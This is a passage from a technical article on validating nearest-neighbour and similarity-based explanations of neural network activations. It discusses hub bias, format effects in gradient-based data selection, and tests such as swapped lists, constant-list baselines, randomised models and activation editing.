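These figures correct for noise within each benchmark, so they are much higher than the cosine between two typical examples. If examples from the same benchmark had an average cosine of 0.1, a corrected value of 0.4 would correspond to a raw average of 0.04. The gradients came only from the answer tokens, so some effect of format is unsurprising.

The pattern nevertheless appears in LESS, a method people use to select training data for a target task by the cosine similarity of gradients. Its published selections contained many examples in the target's format. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool. For two other targets, the matching formats were 2.4 and 1.9 times as common.

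Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format may still improve test scores. They object to treating the selected examples as evidence of shared skills. An obvious next test is to give every example in the pool the same answer format, so that format can no longer determine the ranking.

### Which methods are exposed to which fault

The table combines the measured results with what the formulas imply. "Possible" means the formula allows the fault but these studies didn't isolate it.

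| Method | Common shift | Dominant directions | Hubs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ | No | Severe | No, it uses no neighbour lists |
| CKA with centred coordinates | No | Likely | No |
| ANC | No | Possible if they mix many coordinates | No |
| ILO | Slight for tokens, larger for sentence averages | Possible | Possible, and they could raise the score |
| Matching autoencoder features by cosine | Yes, unless centred | Possible | Only if several features can share one match |
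| Top tokens of attention heads | Yes, unless centred | Possible | Likely, unless scaled to equal length |
| Influence functions and gradient dot products | Possible | Possible | Severe |
| Gradient cosine | Possible | Yes, from answer format | Possible, but not from length |
| Trained linear probe | No | Slight | No |

A trained probe comes closest to avoiding all three faults. Its constant term absorbs a common shift, and it can learn to use directions with little variance. The language probes that used full activations were at least 96% accurate at every layer of all 21 models, including the layers where λ failed. Unlike a neighbour list, however, a probe can only detect labels that someone chose in advance.

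## How to check that a correction made the explanations more accurate

Reducing hubs makes neighbour lists more varied, but varied lists can still be wrong. Replacing every list with five labels drawn at random from the pool would reduce k-skewness to the level expected by chance, but the explanations would be useless.

Geometric measures can mislead in the same way. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which places images and texts in one vector space and classifies an image by the closest class description. They moved the image and text vectors towards each other by subtracting α*g* from every image vector and adding it to every text vector, where *g* is the mean image vector minus the mean text vector. As α grew, the gap between the means shrank steadily, but accuracy, averaged over ten datasets, first rose and then fell, while the predictions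 became concentrated in a few classes.

The formula shows why this can happen. With dot products, the correction changes the score of a class with text vector *t*, relative to the other classes, by

−α *g*·*t* = α (*m*_text·*t* − *m*_image·*t*)

The second term works like centering the queries. The first gives a bonus to classes close to the average text, and favouring central vectors in this way creates hubs. At α = 0.5, where the two means coincide, Sato and colleagues found that classes with a larger total bonus received more predictions in all ten datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.74.

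The tests below measure accuracy more directly, starting with the cheapest.

### Swap the lists between queries

Score each list against its own query, then give every query the list from a different picture and score again. The difference shows how much the lists depend on what they are supposed to describe. In this invented example, the score is the share of lists that a judge accepts:

| Lists | Own list | List from another picture | Difference |
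| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Correction A | **70%** | 62% | 8 points |
| Correction B | 60% | 20% | **40 points** |

Correction A has the highest score, but mostly because its words suit almost any picture. A correction that raises the score without increasing the difference has not made the lists more specific.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) reports this kind of test on descriptions of features inside a robot-control model. A judge used each description to predict which video clips activated the feature. The average score was 0.76 with the right descriptions and 0.58 with shuffled ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores varied widely between features. One description, about carrying an object towards a basket, scored 0.89, but shuffled descriptions scored 0.85 on the same feature. Another scored 0.42, compared with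 0.95 for shuffled ones.

How strict the test is depends on which lists are swapped. The LatentLens judge accepts words for things elsewhere in the picture, so swapping lists between two patches of one photograph might hardly change the score. If so, a lower score after swapping between photographs would show only that the lists fit the right photograph, not the right patch.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used deliberately difficult swaps for explanations written as sentences. For "Alice lent Bob a book", the alternative explanation might come from "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge who saw only the explanation had to say who lent the book, and the score was

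log [ *p*(right answer | own explanation) / *p*(right answer | swapped explanation) ]

An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent scores 0, because it is equally useful for both sentences. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is log 4, or about 1.4.

A forced choice is an even simpler test. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives a judge an explanation of a feature and two images, and asks which image activates the feature more. The benchmark covers 1,000 features with five image pairs each. To test neighbour lists, a judge could see one list and two patches, and choose the patch that the list came from. If the list contained only generic words, the judge would choose correctly about 50% of the time.

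### Score one constant list

If a judge accepts "background" for 40% of image patches, a hub that returns "background" for every patch scores 40%, even though it gives the same explanation for all of them. A correction that raises the score from 30% to 40% might therefore only have replaced a hub that returns a meaningless label with one that returns a generic label.

The problem is worse when a five-word list passes if the judge accepts any one of its words. If the judge accepts each of five generic words for 15% of patches, independently of the others, then using those same five words for every patch scores 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. The right baseline is therefore the best generic list, which a researcher can find by trying words that the judge accepts often, then scoring them on new patches. If the corrected lists don't clearly beat this baseline, their score is no evidence of specific content.

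LatentLens uses the one-in-five rule. Krojer and colleagues compared its judge with human annotators on 1,020 lists and found 84% agreement, which corresponds to a Cohen's κ of 0.68. Cohen's κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and these figures imply that chance alone would give about 51% agreement. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for the annotators, who were the researchers themselves. But a judge that agrees with people can still accept generic words, because people would also accept "background" for many patches.

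Two of the paper's experiments help establish a baseline, although neither scores a constant list. The first tested the network that connects images to the language model after 100 of its 12,000 training steps. The judge accepted 11.7% of lists, compared with about 71% at the end of training. So the judge rejects most lists when the image tokens carry almost no usable content.

The second is the "top" or "bottom" experiment described earlier. It suggests a higher baseline of 38%, 34 points below the usual score. This baseline comes from a few generic words such as "upper". Some of these may be correct readings, since a network trained on position could well encode "upper". Swapping lists between patches from the top and bottom of pictures would show whether "upper" depends on position or appears everywhere.

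The three models corrected by z-scoring stayed above this baseline at every layer, so z-scoring probably recovered some specific content. But the margin is only about 12 points at the worst layers, and the 38% baseline comes from a different model. Scoring a constant list on the three corrected models would show how much of the improvement is specific. With 100 patches per layer, a score of 70% also has a standard error of almost 5 points.

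Tests of pool size also show that the judge is lenient. It still accepted 58% of lists when the pool was cut to a random 0.1% of its vectors, or about 2,500. A pool that small has no precise label for most patches, so broad labels must often be enough to pass.

Counting how many of the five words fit would make the scoring stricter. Lek and colleagues show why usefulness and truth should be scored separately. They tested four published systems that describe activations in sentences. From a description alone, a judge could pick the actual continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or did not support more than three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions.

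### Check the scoring method itself

An automatic score can be high even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained language models and to copies with random weights. A second model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature was active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these predictions were about as good for the random copies as for the trained model. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models.

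Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. The explanations may have been accurate, but they described patterns in the input that remain after random processing. A neighbour list could score well for the same reason if it only returns the word at the query's position. Running the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of the score depends on training.

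Scores based on embedding similarity can also mislead because the scoring model can have its own hubs. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, found a single text that matched or beat human-written captions in similarity to many unrelated images. When such a score is used to evaluate a correction, a generic label might score highest because it is a hub in the scoring model. Using a different model for scoring doesn't rule this out, so the scorer needs the swap and constant-list tests as well.

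### Hide known answers in the pool

To test whether labels are correct, and not just plausible to a judge, you can add labelled vectors with known matching queries to the pool. You can then measure how often the right label appears in the top five for those queries, before and after the correction.

The queries must be the same kind of activations that the explanations will cover. If both query and answer are text activations, the test can't detect an offset between image tokens and text. Photographs with a printed word on them are a good source of image queries, because a patch showing the word "couch" has an obvious right answer. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* builds such a collection by placing random English words over photographs, though it uses them to find the parts of a model that read text.

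Recovery should be measured separately for common and rare labels. Suppose 300 queries show sky and 100 show one of many rare objects. If a correction raises recovery from 20% to 70% for the rare objects but lowers it from 90% to 70% for sky, the total barely changes, from 290 correct answers to 280. Someone looking for rare objects would still prefer the corrected version. A fall in both groups would count against the correction for any purpose.

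The measure also has to penalise trivial answers. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* tests whether a lens can mark which image tokens contain a named object. Only 15.7% of tokens do, so a method that marks nothing is 84.3% accurate. The paper therefore uses overlap instead, which is the number of correctly marked tokens divided by the number that are marked, contain the object, or both.

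Overlap also has a trivial baseline, since marking every token gives a score equal to the object's share of the picture, about 0.16 on average. On Qwen3-VL-8B, LogitLens scored 0.161, a control that used randomly chosen attention heads scored 0.167, and the paper's own method scored 0.190. All three are close to the baseline, so these scores are weak evidence of how well any of them locates objects. Average precision separated them better, with scores of 0.374 for LogitLens, 0.302 for the control and 0.407 for the paper's method.

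### Repeat with another pool or query bank

If an explanation describes the activation, most of it should stay the same when the pool or query bank changes. One test is to split the source texts in half, build a pool from each half, apply the correction to each pool separately, and count how many labels the two lists share. Synonyms and forms of the same word, such as "clock" and "clocks", should count as matches because they don't contradict each other.

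Low agreement counts against the correction, but high agreement is not enough to support it, because a hub caused by a common shift will probably have a counterpart in both halves, and its label may come back every time. The baseline is the agreement between lists for unrelated queries. If the two halves share four labels for the same query and 3.5 for unrelated queries, most of the agreement comes from hubs.

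When Krojer and colleagues retrained the connecting network from a different random start, the share of interpretable tokens changed by only 0.4 points, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest tokens stayed the same. They describe the new neighbours as highly similar concepts. Retraining also changes the image tokens, so this result doesn't measure the stability of the search alone, but it shows roughly how much the lists can vary while the score stays almost the same.

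### Change the activation and watch the output

A label can pass every test described so far and still describe something the model never uses. A reviewer of the LatentLens paper asked how anyone could know that the top five neighbours influence the model's behaviour and are not a side effect. Krojer and colleagues answered that they did not know. They had tried setting either the more or the less interpretable tokens to zero and comparing the captions, but some models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to publish.

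They also defended leaving the question open, arguing that one paper can carefully establish a pattern across many models and leave its effects for another to study, and that a rushed final section on behaviour may do more harm than good. This is a fair defence of a claim about which text activations resemble image tokens. It helps less in choosing a correction, because each correction changes what counts as resemblance, and the model's behaviour is one of the few checks that don't depend on how resemblance is defined.

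LatentLens also shows that a model can have more image tokens with acceptable labels and still write worse captions. With Llama 3 as the language model, 77% of image tokens were interpretable when the vision encoder was DINOv2 and 62% when it was SigLIP, but the captions scored 4.5 out of 10 with DINOv2 and 7.0 with SigLIP.

Deleting a token tests whether the activation matters, but not whether its label is right. A better test moves the activation from one label towards another. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* replaces an activation *a* with

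*a* − λ*v*_old + αλ*v*_new, where λ = (*a*·*v*_old) / |*v*_old|²

Here *v*_old and *v*_new are the directions for the old and new concepts, and α sets the strength of the new one. If the old concept is absent, λ is near zero and almost nothing changes. After an edit from "ant" to "iPod", the model described a red-brown iPod resting on a green plant stem. The researchers tested 256 images and checked whether the new concept appeared, the old one disappeared, and the rest of the caption stayed the same. The edits worked best with α above 1, but in an initial test an α of 10 damaged the rest of the description.

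The same method can compare two neighbour lists. Suppose the uncorrected list for a patch begins with "photo" and the corrected one with "clocks". The test is to remove each direction in turn and see which removal makes the caption stop mentioning the clock. If removing "clocks" has no more effect than removing "photo", or than removing a random direction by the same amount, the test doesn't support the correction.

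The directions should be stored vectors minus the pool mean, in the model's original units. With raw vectors, an edit at α = 4 would also add about three extra copies of any large shift that the vectors share, which alone might change the output. A successful edit shows that the model can respond to the direction, but a strong edit may produce an output that the original activation would never have caused.

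### What to disclose

Missing details can change how a result reads. The 40.5-point advantage over LatentLens that *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* reports on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, for example, is less impressive to a reader who knows that LatentLens ran without z-scoring. A report of nearest-neighbour explanations should therefore give:

- the source of the pool, its size, its layers and how it handles duplicates
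- the similarity measure, the length of the lists and any labels filtered out
- the correction, with the data that supplied its means, variances or query bank
- the largest hub counts and their labels, before and after the correction
- the scoring rule, the judge's instructions and its agreement with people
- scores for swapped lists, the best constant list and a randomised or barely trained model
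- recovery of known answers, separately for common and rare labels
- whether anyone tested the labels by changing activations, and what happened to the output
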